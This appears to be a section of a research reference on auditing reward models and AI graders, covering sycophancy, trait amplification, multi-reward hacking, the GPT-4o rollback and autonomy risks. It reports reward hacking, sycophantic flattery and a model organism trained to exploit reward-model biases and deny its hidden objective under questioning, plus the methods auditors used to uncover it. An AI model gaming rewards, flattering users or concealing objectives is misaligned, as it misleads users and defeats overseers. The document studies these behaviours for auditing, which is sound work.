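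The test measures the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped (the verdict shift rate) and the share of explanations that mention the label (the cue acknowledgment rate). *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses the same measures and treats a high shift rate with low acknowledgment as the sign of an unfaithful grader. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) applies the idea to length and confidence cues and compares two prompts intended to reduce the problem. One prompt makes the grader commit to its evidence before it scores and ranks the responses.

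Labels are an easy case because nobody would defend a date as a reason to prefer an answer. A preference for flattery would be harder to catch, since a grader can call flattery a "supportive tone" and appear to be applying its rubric. Even an explanation that mentions the trait doesn't prove that the trait affected the grade. As He and colleagues found with reward models, an explanation can describe a real difference between the responses and still fail an editing test.

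An auditor can use a grader's stated reasons to decide which traits to test. Suppose the grader writes that it chose the longer of two replies because that reply "helps the user grow". The auditor can replace the sentences that teach something with others of the same length that teach nothing. If the grader still chooses the reply as often, the stated reason probably didn't cause its choice.

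## Checking whether a rewarded trait reaches the trained model

An AI grader may choose the reply with an explanation in 70% of pairs, yet an assistant trained on its verdicts may explain no more than before. A preference that looks too slight to matter in an audit may still become a habit that users complain about. Whether a rewarded trait becomes more common in the trained model depends mainly on how strongly training selects for high scores, how often the model already produces the trait, and whether the other reward signals reward or penalize it.

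### A rare trait under best-of-N

In this invented example, 5% of an assistant's replies open with praise for the user. The reward model gives these replies a bonus of half a standard deviation (a Cohen's d of 0.5). A developer samples N replies to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

The calculation assumes that the replies are independent, that the base rate and the bonus are the same for every prompt, and that no other signal affects the choice. It also assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, with the same spread for replies with and without praise. A reply with score r wins if the other N − 1 replies all score lower, so

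share of chosen replies with praise = N × 0.05 × ∫ f(r − b) F(r)^(N−1) dr,

where f is the normal density, b is the bonus and F(r) is the share of all replies that score below r.

| Effect of praise on the score | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.5 standard deviations | 5% | 7.7% | 10.6% | 13.5% |
| Bonus of 1 standard deviation | 5% | 10.6% | 18.7% | 28.7% |
| Praise always beats no praise | 5% | 18.5% | 56.0% | 96.2% |

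With the smaller bonus, a reply with praise would score higher than a random reply without it 64% of the time. Selection at N = 64 nearly triples the praise, but most users still receive none. At N = 64, the larger bonus has more than twice the effect of the smaller one, because a slightly higher starting score makes a very high score much easier to reach.

These figures depend heavily on the shape of the score distribution. Under a Gumbel distribution, which produces very high scores more often, a bonus of half a standard deviation would raise the share to only about 9%, however large N became. The best replies' scores would be further apart, so the bonus would less often change which reply is selected. An auditor should therefore run best-of-N with the real scorer instead of relying on a formula that assumes a distribution.

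Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a result that holds for any distribution:

change in the trait's rate = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

Here g is 1 if a reply has the trait and 0 otherwise, and U is the share of the model's replies that score no higher than this one. When N is large, raising U to the power N − 1 gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring replies. The trait becomes more common if it is overrepresented among them, even if replies with the trait get ordinary scores on average.

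They tested this on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's answer. For each prompt, they collected 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N produced more agreement as N grew, and on the rest it produced less. This was a real test of the prediction because they had measured the score gaps on a different model's replies.

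Reinforcement learning can amplify a rewarded trait more than best-of-N does. In the idealized version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training with the usual penalty on drift from the starting model multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the optimization pressure. If praise only adds a bonus b to the reward, the odds of praise grow by a factor of e^(βb). With b at 0.5 and β at 2, praise rises from 5% to 12.5%, close to the best-of-64 figure. With β at 6, it reaches 51%. The formula only approximates real training, but it shows why a small bonus can matter after a long run.

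### Traits the model rarely produces

Best-of-N can only select from responses the model writes. If the praise rate started at 0.1%, the smaller bonus would raise it to about 0.3% at N = 64, and if it started at zero, it would stay there.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, found a similar limit in reinforcement learning. They rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it.

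A low starting rate offers less protection when the reward gives partial credit. Clay and colleagues also report that models can learn behaviour they almost never show at first if the reward rises as they get closer to it. Reward models give graded scores, so training could move an assistant from polite openings to compliments, then to extravagant praise that the original model would hardly ever have written. An auditor who finds no extravagant praise in the samples should also test whether milder versions raise the score.

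### Adding signals together

Developers commonly combine several rewards in a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K.

Replies can earn the same total reward in different ways. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earned two points out of three. As these became more common in the samples, few correct answers remained for training to reinforce.

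All three rewards measured something the developers wanted, but training on them lowered the average accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters from 56% to 38% across three maths benchmarks. When Yuan and colleagues raised the weights of lagging rewards during training, accuracy reached 61%, though the format score was 70 instead of 94. An assistant rewarded for both a warm tone and sound advice could raise its total reward mostly through tone, because tone is probably as easy to add to every reply as good formatting, while sound advice is as hard to produce as a correct answer.

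How a developer checks each component also matters. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a reward for visual evidence worsened reward hacking when a keyword search verified the evidence. A corresponding change helped when a vision-language model was the judge.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

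OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer post on 2 May, it explained that the update had combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

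OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but invented ones show how this can happen. Suppose a primary signal lowers a flattering reply's score by 0.5 and user ratings raise it by 1.0.

| Weights (primary, ratings) | Net effect of flattery |
|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | −0.35 + 0.3 = −0.05 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | −0.3 + 0.4 = +0.1 |

If two teams each propose moving 0.1 of the weight to the ratings, each can show that flattery still loses under its own change. Flattery wins only if the developer adopts both changes. Neither signal has changed, so auditing each signal alone would give the same results as before.

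OpenAI's checks before launch missed the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it, and the company launched it. The A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Like the new reward signal, these come close to measuring momentary satisfaction, so agreement between the test and the signal was weak evidence that the update was good for users.

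The company promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release. In its first post, OpenAI also said it would change how it collects feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Its explanation of the cause was an "early assessment" that outsiders can't check without the signals and weights.

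Later OpenAI research supports part of that account. Sodhi and colleagues describe the preferences in their ordinary users' reward model as mildly sycophantic, and compare the risk of optimizing for them to the GPT-4o failure. This doesn't show that the same reward model caused the 2025 failure.

### A small reward that spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a stranger case in more detail. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins.

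The investigators compared reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. This comparison resembles the naive method that Reber and colleagues criticize, and the outputs could also differ in other ways, such as general playfulness. But it identified one reward signal among the many used in training, and mentions of the creatures rose as training went on.

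Developers applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI suggests a feedback loop: the model wrote more creature metaphors, some of those outputs became example responses for later training, and the model then became more likely to write them. A search of the example responses for GPT-5.5 found many with the two words. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

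A habit of mentioning goblins does little harm, but a habit of reassuring users could do a good deal if it spread in the same way, from a "supportive friend" personality to medical questions. The designers might never have tested the reward on medical questions.

A developer can check for such effects before and during training. Before training, it can score counterfactual pairs with each signal and with the full weighted sum, then run best-of-N on that sum, which researchers have also done to test for disempowering replies. During training, it can measure how often the trait appears in samples from successive checkpoints, both on prompts where the reward applies and on others. This second check is necessary because best-of-N doesn't change the language model, so it can't show whether the trait spreads from one kind of prompt to another. The developer needs to test the sum again whenever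 a weight changes.

### Working backwards from the trained model

Auditors outside the developer usually have to start from the assistant and infer what its training rewarded. In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game to test how well people can do this. Its researchers trained a model to exploit errors in reward models and to conceal that objective, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model. The three teams that could study the model's internals and search its training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed to find the objective, according to a United Nations University summary of the game.

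Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model in December 2025 from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data, so that others could test their methods on it. They proceeded in three stages:

1. They trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to one, reward models like recipes that contain chocolate. According to another, they penalize health advice that encourages the user to see a doctor.
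2. They trained it to prefer replies that exploited these biases over replies that didn't, while holding back examples of five biases. The original researchers had used example responses and reinforcement learning. The replication used direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model.
3. They trained it to deny the objective under questioning.

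After the second stage, the model also exploited the five held-back biases more often, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits. This is the most worrying result for an auditor of user benefit, because a model that learns to seek whatever its scorer rewards could pick up preferences that no auditor had seen in its behaviour.

The replication also strengthened the case against relying on conversation. After the third stage, the model almost never confessed when another AI model questioned it, even when the questioner knew the secret. In the original study, 1.2% of samples revealed information about the biases when the model was asked to write the user's side of a conversation, and 11.4% did when it was asked to continue a description of the assistant. Both methods essentially failed on the replica. Sheshadri and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active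 where the model exploited a bias, although the autoencoder wasn't trained on this model. The feature was also active on chemistry and other technical text, and because they didn't run a new game, they don't know whether it would have led a team to the answer.

AI agents have since played the game with similar tools. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools found the objective in 13% of runs, and combining the findings of many parallel agents raised the success rate to 42%. Access to the model's internals and a search tool for the training data were key to finding the objective. The developers had also used this game while building the agents, so the rates may be inflated. A 2026 paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, reports that agents with a newer tool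 that produces descriptions in ordinary language could find the root cause without the training data.

The game differs from an ordinary audit in ways that affect what it shows. Its model had read about the biases and learned to hide its motive, whereas an assistant that flatters because flattery scored well need not represent any such motive. That assistant's flattery would be easier to notice, but its cause could be harder to find because there might be no hidden objective to uncover.

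Records of how a model's behaviour changed during training would help show whether a rewarded trait reached it. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) gives a language model the responses from successive training iterations and asks it to name objectives that training seems to be optimizing and that show a clear trend. Outsiders rarely have these intermediate versions, and the public releases they can compare differ in data and instructions as well as rewards. They could see that GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, but they would have had little reason to suspect a reward for the Nerdy personality, because GPT-5.5 never launched with it.

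## What audits have found about approval, autonomy and vulnerable users

Auditors have studied sycophancy more closely than any other trait related to user benefit, so there is far more evidence about approval than about autonomy or vulnerable users. Researchers have measured sycophancy in human labels, in reward models, and in assistants at various stages of training. A finding at one of these points may not hold at the next, which explains some of the disagreement between studies.

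### Agreement with the user in human labels

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether human labels reward agreement with the user. The researchers sampled 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. A regression estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, with the other features held constant. It predicted the raters' choices on new pairs 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model (roughly 72%).

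Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which response won. The effect was modest, since no feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points from 50%. Truthful responses were also more likely to win, so these labels rewarded both momentary satisfaction and accurate beliefs. The regression can't show whether agreement or truthfulness would win when a user is mistaken, because it gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong.

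Many requests for advice have no correct answer to check against, so Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, define sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's self-image. They used GPT-4o to mark responses for four behaviours: validating the user's emotions without criticism, hedging instead of giving direct guidance, suggesting ways to cope that leave the situation unchanged, and accepting the user's framing of the problem. They then compared the preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice in existing preference datasets (946 from PRISM, 359 from LMSYS and 99 from UltraFeedback).

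Preferred responses contained significantly more emotional validation and hedging than rejected ones, but did not differ significantly on the other two behaviours. When one user who hated winter asked how to get through it, only the preferred response began by acknowledging the feeling.

Only the result on emotional validation clearly favours momentary satisfaction. Hedged suggestions leave the decision with the user, so someone who defines user benefit as control over one's own life might also welcome them, as long as the response states any disagreement openly. The result on framing is hard to interpret because raters may rarely have seen a response that challenged the user's assumptions. In a separate test on open-ended advice questions, language models accepted the user's framing in 90% of their responses, compared with 60% for people. If the preference data were similar, the labels could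 not have shown a preference for responses that challenged the user.

Neither study assessed whether the user deserved the agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, Meta, October 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Its AI grader first judges whether the claim is valid, then rates the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched human judgments on about 92% of 299 test items and 93% of another 99.

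They applied the grader to 41,783 conversations from three preference datasets. Their main measure is a margin:

margin = share of pairs where the preferred response agreed more − share where it agreed less.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
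| Margin, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, valid claims about the user's own actions and work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Margin, contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Margin, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for validation is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. They argue that this weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Their figures support the conclusion for HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, but in Chatbot Arena the largest margin they list is for moral claims that the grader judged invalid, where agreement misleads users most.

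That figure may be imprecise. The researchers report results for any group of more than 100 pairs, and a group close to that minimum would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The grader also had to decide which moral claims were invalid, and people would dispute some of those decisions.

The many ties are less reassuring than they seem, because when both responses agree with the user to the same degree, the label can't show whether the rater wanted agreement. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable response in 59% of pairs in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and in 52% in Community Alignment. The first two figures are similar to the preference for overlong responses that Findeis and colleagues found in Chatbot Arena (57%). Training can enlarge a preference of that size, as the best-of-N calculations showed.

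Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own prompts, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only imagined having written the requests. That could explain why Chatbot Arena's voters had a stronger preference than HH-RLHF's crowdworkers for replies that agreed with weak moral claims. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Community Alignment's raters also started their own conversations and showed almost no such preference. That dataset's focus on values may have affected how its raters chose.

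All three studies found that raters slightly prefer agreeable responses, but their findings conflict on how much of this preference is a fault. Preferring agreement with valid claims fits every conception of user benefit, so only the results on doubtful claims help distinguish the conceptions, and those results differ between datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained mostly on valid claims could still learn that agreement itself is good.

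### Agreement in reward models

In their 2023 study, Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic calls a preference model. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each, they compared a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception with two kinds of truthful reply, a bare correction and a correction that explained the mistake.

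The reward model preferred the sycophantic reply to the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually preferred the explained correction to the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic one 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so their errors show how hard it was to spot a convincing falsehood rather than how much people like hearing that they are right.

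The 95% probably overstates the reward model's preference for agreement. The researchers picked each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 samples according to a related reward model, while people wrote the bare corrections without further details. Part of the gap could reflect a preference for fuller, more polished text. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer, and it suggests that this reward model favored accurate beliefs when the reply argued for them and the model could recognize the error.

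The same caution applies to refusals, which lost heavily in the Chatbot Arena labels that Movva and colleagues analysed. A scorer that ranks refusals low may be penalising all refusals or only those that offer no explanation or help. An auditor can test this by scoring three replies to requests that an assistant should not fully carry out: a one-line refusal, a refusal that gives its reason, and a reply that supplies the harmless part of what the user wanted. The partial answer should score highest if benefit means momentary satisfaction or giving users what they asked for. It should also score highest if benefit means control, because it gives the user something to act on, and the explained refusal should then score above the one-line refusal. A scorer that put the one-line refusal first would fit none of these conceptions, though it might suit a developer worried about blame.

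Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues drew 32 responses per prompt from an earlier model and selected the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N. This made responses less likely to adopt the user's wrong answers or repeat the user's mistakes. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to give warmer feedback on work they liked. Best-of-N started from a different model and used different prompts, so its results can't be used to predict how much sycophancy training will produce.

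The researchers began each conversation given to the reward model with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. With best-of-N, the reward model then consistently selected less sycophantic responses than it did without the exchange. It could evidently tell truthful replies from flattering ones more often than its ordinary scores suggested.

The reward model also did much worse than a perfect judge of truth. When the sampled model was told to be sycophantic, the reward model's top choice from 4,096 replies was still sycophantic for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. A selector that always preferred the truth would have chosen a sycophantic reply for about 25%.

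Reward models have improved since then, but Fein and colleagues still found sycophancy in their 2026 tests of five models, most of which ranked near the top of the benchmarks. Uncertainty also involves a choice between pleasing and informing the user, and the models' accuracy in picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer opened with an expression of doubt.

Fein and colleagues had difficulty removing sycophancy with a single direction. They suggest that because features such as agreement are correlated with quality in the preference data, correcting one may only shift the bias to another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' margins fit that explanation. If raters prefer agreement partly because many users' claims are true, agreement is evidence of a good answer, and a reward model may learn to treat it that way.

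### Where the habit begins

A scorer that rewards sycophancy may not have caused the sycophancy in the model it trained. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three families of open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) at each stage of training. They used three benchmarks, which cover giving up correct answers under pushback, echoing the user's opinions, and social sycophancy as Cheng and colleagues define it.

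The models' sycophancy was mostly in place before preference training. After they had learned from example responses, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it the same in the other five. Three of the four increases involved OLMo 3. Yang and colleagues also searched the training data with an internal direction associated with sycophancy, and the datasets that activated it most were all collections of example responses.

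This is good evidence against blaming preference data alone, but its use for auditing scorers is limited. The models have 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their developers used direct preference optimization or a close relative, with no separate reward model, so the comparison doesn't test the effects of prolonged reinforcement learning against a reward model. The example responses may also come from assistants trained on human approval, in which case preferences could enter through the examples, much as OpenAI suspects creature metaphors did in the goblin case.

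OLMo 3's rate of echoing users' opinions rose from 79.6% to 81.8% during preference training, and then to 93.5% by the final version. The model went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which checks whether answers are correct, between the last two measurements. Sycophancy may therefore have risen more during training with a scorer that doesn't judge opinions than during preference training. The same stage raised Tülu 3's rate only from 92.0% to 93.5%, so the OLMo 3 result may be specific to how that model was trained.

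Developers need to know whether a scorer removes habits the model already has. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning, which suggests that earlier training contributed. They reasoned that a reward model that strongly disfavoured sycophancy would have trained it out, but that didn't happen.

Rubrics can also lead AI graders to favour sycophantic replies. From 3,602 values that assistants express in real conversations, Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 that seemed likely to have this effect, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote two rubrics for each, one rewarding the value and one rewarding its opposite. Although the instructions never mentioned sycophancy, the supportiveness rubric penalized responses that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony rubric rewarded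 responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

They used each rubric to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 1,000 steps. On average, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for those trained towards the opposites and 37.9% for those trained with a neutral grader. The gap between the values and their opposites was in the same direction for all 20 values, and its average grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to nearly 3 at step 1,000.

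The effect is small, though it was still growing when training stopped, and the researchers had chosen the values to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment also shows how the idea of user benefit that a grader rewards can change without anyone intending it. A developer who asks for supportiveness may have the user's longer-term interests in mind, while the grader's rubric describes momentary satisfaction.

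### What users lose when they get the response they prefer

The evidence so far shows that people and reward models sometimes favour agreement, which is a problem only if the agreement does harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. After a single interaction with a sycophantic AI, participants were less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with another person, and more convinced that they were right. They still trusted and preferred the sycophantic models.

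Judging responses by momentary satisfaction therefore gives different results from judging them by longer-term goods, in practice as well as in constructed examples. If the participants had given thumbs-up labels, a reward model trained on those labels would probably have learned to give higher scores to the responses that made people less willing to repair a conflict. The experiments measured what participants intended after one interaction, so they don't show whether real relationships suffered. None of the four conceptions counts the harm to the other person in the quarrel.

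### Autonomy

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, for what they call situational disempowerment. They asked whether a conversation could give someone a false picture of the facts, lead them to value judgments that aren't really their own, or have them act against what they care about. They treated each of these as a matter of degree.

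The researchers could rarely tell from a chat log what a user valued or did afterwards, so they mostly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user. The most common form of severe potential, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though rates of severe potential were much higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships.

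Like the woman in the example who keeps asking for replies to her sister, some users asked for ready-to-send romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges in a conversation. The assistant supplied the exact words, the emojis and the time to send them, and the users came back for the next instruction. In other cases, users sent messages the assistant had drafted and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

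Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential nevertheless received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline rate. People who leave ratings may differ from those who don't, and they rate before they know how things turn out. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the result may reflect a weakness of training on short-term preferences, but say it could also reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. If so, some of these users got what they wanted both in the moment and on reflection.

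The researchers also used synthetic prompts to test a reward model trained explicitly to be helpful, honest and harmless. It sometimes preferred the response with the greater potential to disempower users and did not reliably discourage such responses. This is evidence against the reward model rewarding users' control over their own lives, but it doesn't show that the model favours dependence, because an indifferent model would produce the same pattern. Under best-of-N, a scorer indifferent to a trait leaves it as common as before, so an assistant that takes over decisions in 5% of its replies would still do so in about 5%, however many samples the developer drew.

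A reward model's indifference to user autonomy may be simple to fix. An auditor could adapt the exchange that made Claude 2's reward model select more truthful replies, beginning each conversation with a user who asks for help in making up her own mind, then checking whether the reward model's ranking changes. If it does, the reward model can distinguish replies that support autonomy from those that don't, but hasn't learned to favor them by default.

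The paper's definition of disempowerment is narrower than the conception of control used in this reference. Sharma and colleagues don't count the loss of a skill as disempowering unless people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. They compare other losses to no longer being able to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. They also don't treat deference as a problem in itself. By this standard, a ready-made reply to the sister is harmless if it expresses what the user means, even on the third request. A grader built on this definition might therefore score the reply the same with or without an explanation, whereas a grader built on the broader conception would favor including one.

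The definition also limits what an assistant may do for someone's own good. Sharma and colleagues hold that people have to discover their own values, so an assistant that substitutes its own judgment risks disempowering the user "however well-intentioned" it is. A scorer based on users' longer-term good could fail their test by rewarding replies that press a user towards a reconciliation she doesn't want.

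Respect for autonomy is also easy to imitate in text. An assistant could tell a user who was at fault in her quarrel, what to say and when to say it, then close with "but of course, it's your decision". An AI grader meant to reward respect for autonomy might give credit for that last sentence, and training against the grader would then teach the assistant to add it. An auditor can test for this by adding only that sentence to replies that leave the user nothing to decide and checking whether the rating improves.

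Rubrics can also err in the other direction by treating deference to the user as respect for autonomy. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, the rubric for "user-centricity" rewarded responses that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation". That is reasonable when a user describes her own feelings, but when she describes what her sister was thinking, it can lead the grader to reward agreement with a guess.

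### Vulnerable users

Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, and the potential for disempowerment mostly rose with such signs. A reward model may treat these users differently than it does users on average, and an audit that describes every user in the same neutral way would miss the difference.

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, tested whether reward models' scores for the same response change with the user's psychological state. They built user profiles from 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people, with three posts per person from different forums, so the same person could seem anxious in one profile and confident in another. The scores did change with the profile, but in conflicting directions. One reward model favoured a vulnerable user whom another penalized most. Harry and colleagues warn that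 developers may accidentally train assistants to prioritize or neglect vulnerable users, depending on which reward model they use.

The profiles describe real people only roughly. Harry and colleagues had GPT-4o answer personality and values questionnaires as if it were the author of each post, once using features extracted by each of two tools. The two sets of answers correlated at only 0.06 on average for single dimensions such as neuroticism. They correlated at 0.71 across whole profiles, but that may partly reflect a shape common to most profiles. Inaccuracy in the profiles matters less for the reward models, which respond to the description whether or not it is accurate.

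A more serious difficulty is that changing the description of the user changes the prompt, and a reward model's scores on different prompts are not comparable. A reward model could score every reply lower for anxious users and still rank them in the same order.

Harry and colleagues describe a student, John, who asks a professor for help, once in a panic and once full of confidence. To illustrate the problem, the invented scores below show how two reward models might each rate a reply that reassures him before answering and a reply that answers immediately.

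| Reward model | John's state | Reassurance first | Straight to the question | Chance that reassurance wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Anxious | 1.0 | 0.4 | 65% |
| A | Confident | 3.0 | 2.4 | 65% |
| B | Anxious | 1.0 | 0.2 | 69% |
| B | Confident | 1.0 | 1.8 | 31% |

An auditor who scored only the reassuring reply would report that model A penalizes anxious users by 2 points and that model B treats both states alike. In training, model A would favour reassurance equally in both states, because best-of-N compares replies to the same prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' reinforcement learning method also compares replies to the same prompt, so a constant difference cancels out. Only model B would train the assistant to treat the two Johns differently.

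Score differences between users can also matter when a developer uses a reward model to choose examples for later training. Keeping only the conversations that model A scores highest would discard many conversations with anxious users. That would be the accident that Harry and colleagues fear, and it would leave few examples for training the assistant to help such people.

Even a true difference in ranking, like model B's, isn't necessarily a fault, because what benefits a user often depends on the person. Harry and colleagues' complaint about evaluators "reacting to the student, not the teaching" could suggest that an evaluator should judge the response, ignore who asked, and ideally give identical scores. But their own example of good practice is a professor who gives John the same information in both states, with reassurance first when he is anxious. A scorer that rewarded momentary satisfaction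 would favour that adjustment, since a frightened student would probably rate the reassuring reply higher. A scorer that rewarded longer-term benefit would also favour it, if reassurance helps him keep working. A scorer that ignored John's state would reward the same reply both times and fail to encourage what the professor does.

The better test is whether a scorer accepts reasonable changes in tone, order and pace to suit the user's state, but still requires the reply to be accurate, correct dangerous mistakes and mention serious risks. A scorer that relaxed those requirements for an anxious user would be failing the person a bad reply could harm most.

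Tests of finished assistants suggest that information about a user can easily make a model too agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 language models prompts containing claims that called for some resistance, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. A matching profile placed just before the prompt raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of prompts whose users seemed unreceptive to disagreement and 14.0% of those whose users seemed open to it.

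Human labels are inconsistent on whether higher stakes should make a scorer favour agreement more or less. In the same researchers' analysis of preference data, the margin in favour of agreement rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. How a reward model treats someone about to make a dangerous decision could therefore depend on which dataset its developer used.

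An auditor can apply these findings by testing a scorer with one false claim, such as that it is safe to stop a prescribed medicine abruptly. She writes one version of the prompt from a calm user and another from a frightened user who resists being contradicted. For each version, she scores a reply that agrees with the claim, a blunt correction and a gentle correction. It is reasonable for the gentle correction's score to rise relative to the blunt one's when the user is frightened. If the agreeing reply's score rises relative to both corrections, the scorer is rewarding agreement with the user whom it is most likely to harm.

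## What access each method needs from the developer

The test with the frightened user requires a few written replies and a scorer to rate them. Researchers can run it on open reward models, which anyone can download. Commercial developers mostly keep their scorers private, so outside auditors need their cooperation, and some methods require more of it than others.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the system's weights, activations and gradients, and grey-box access adds some of these. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about how the developer built the system, such as its data, code and documentation.

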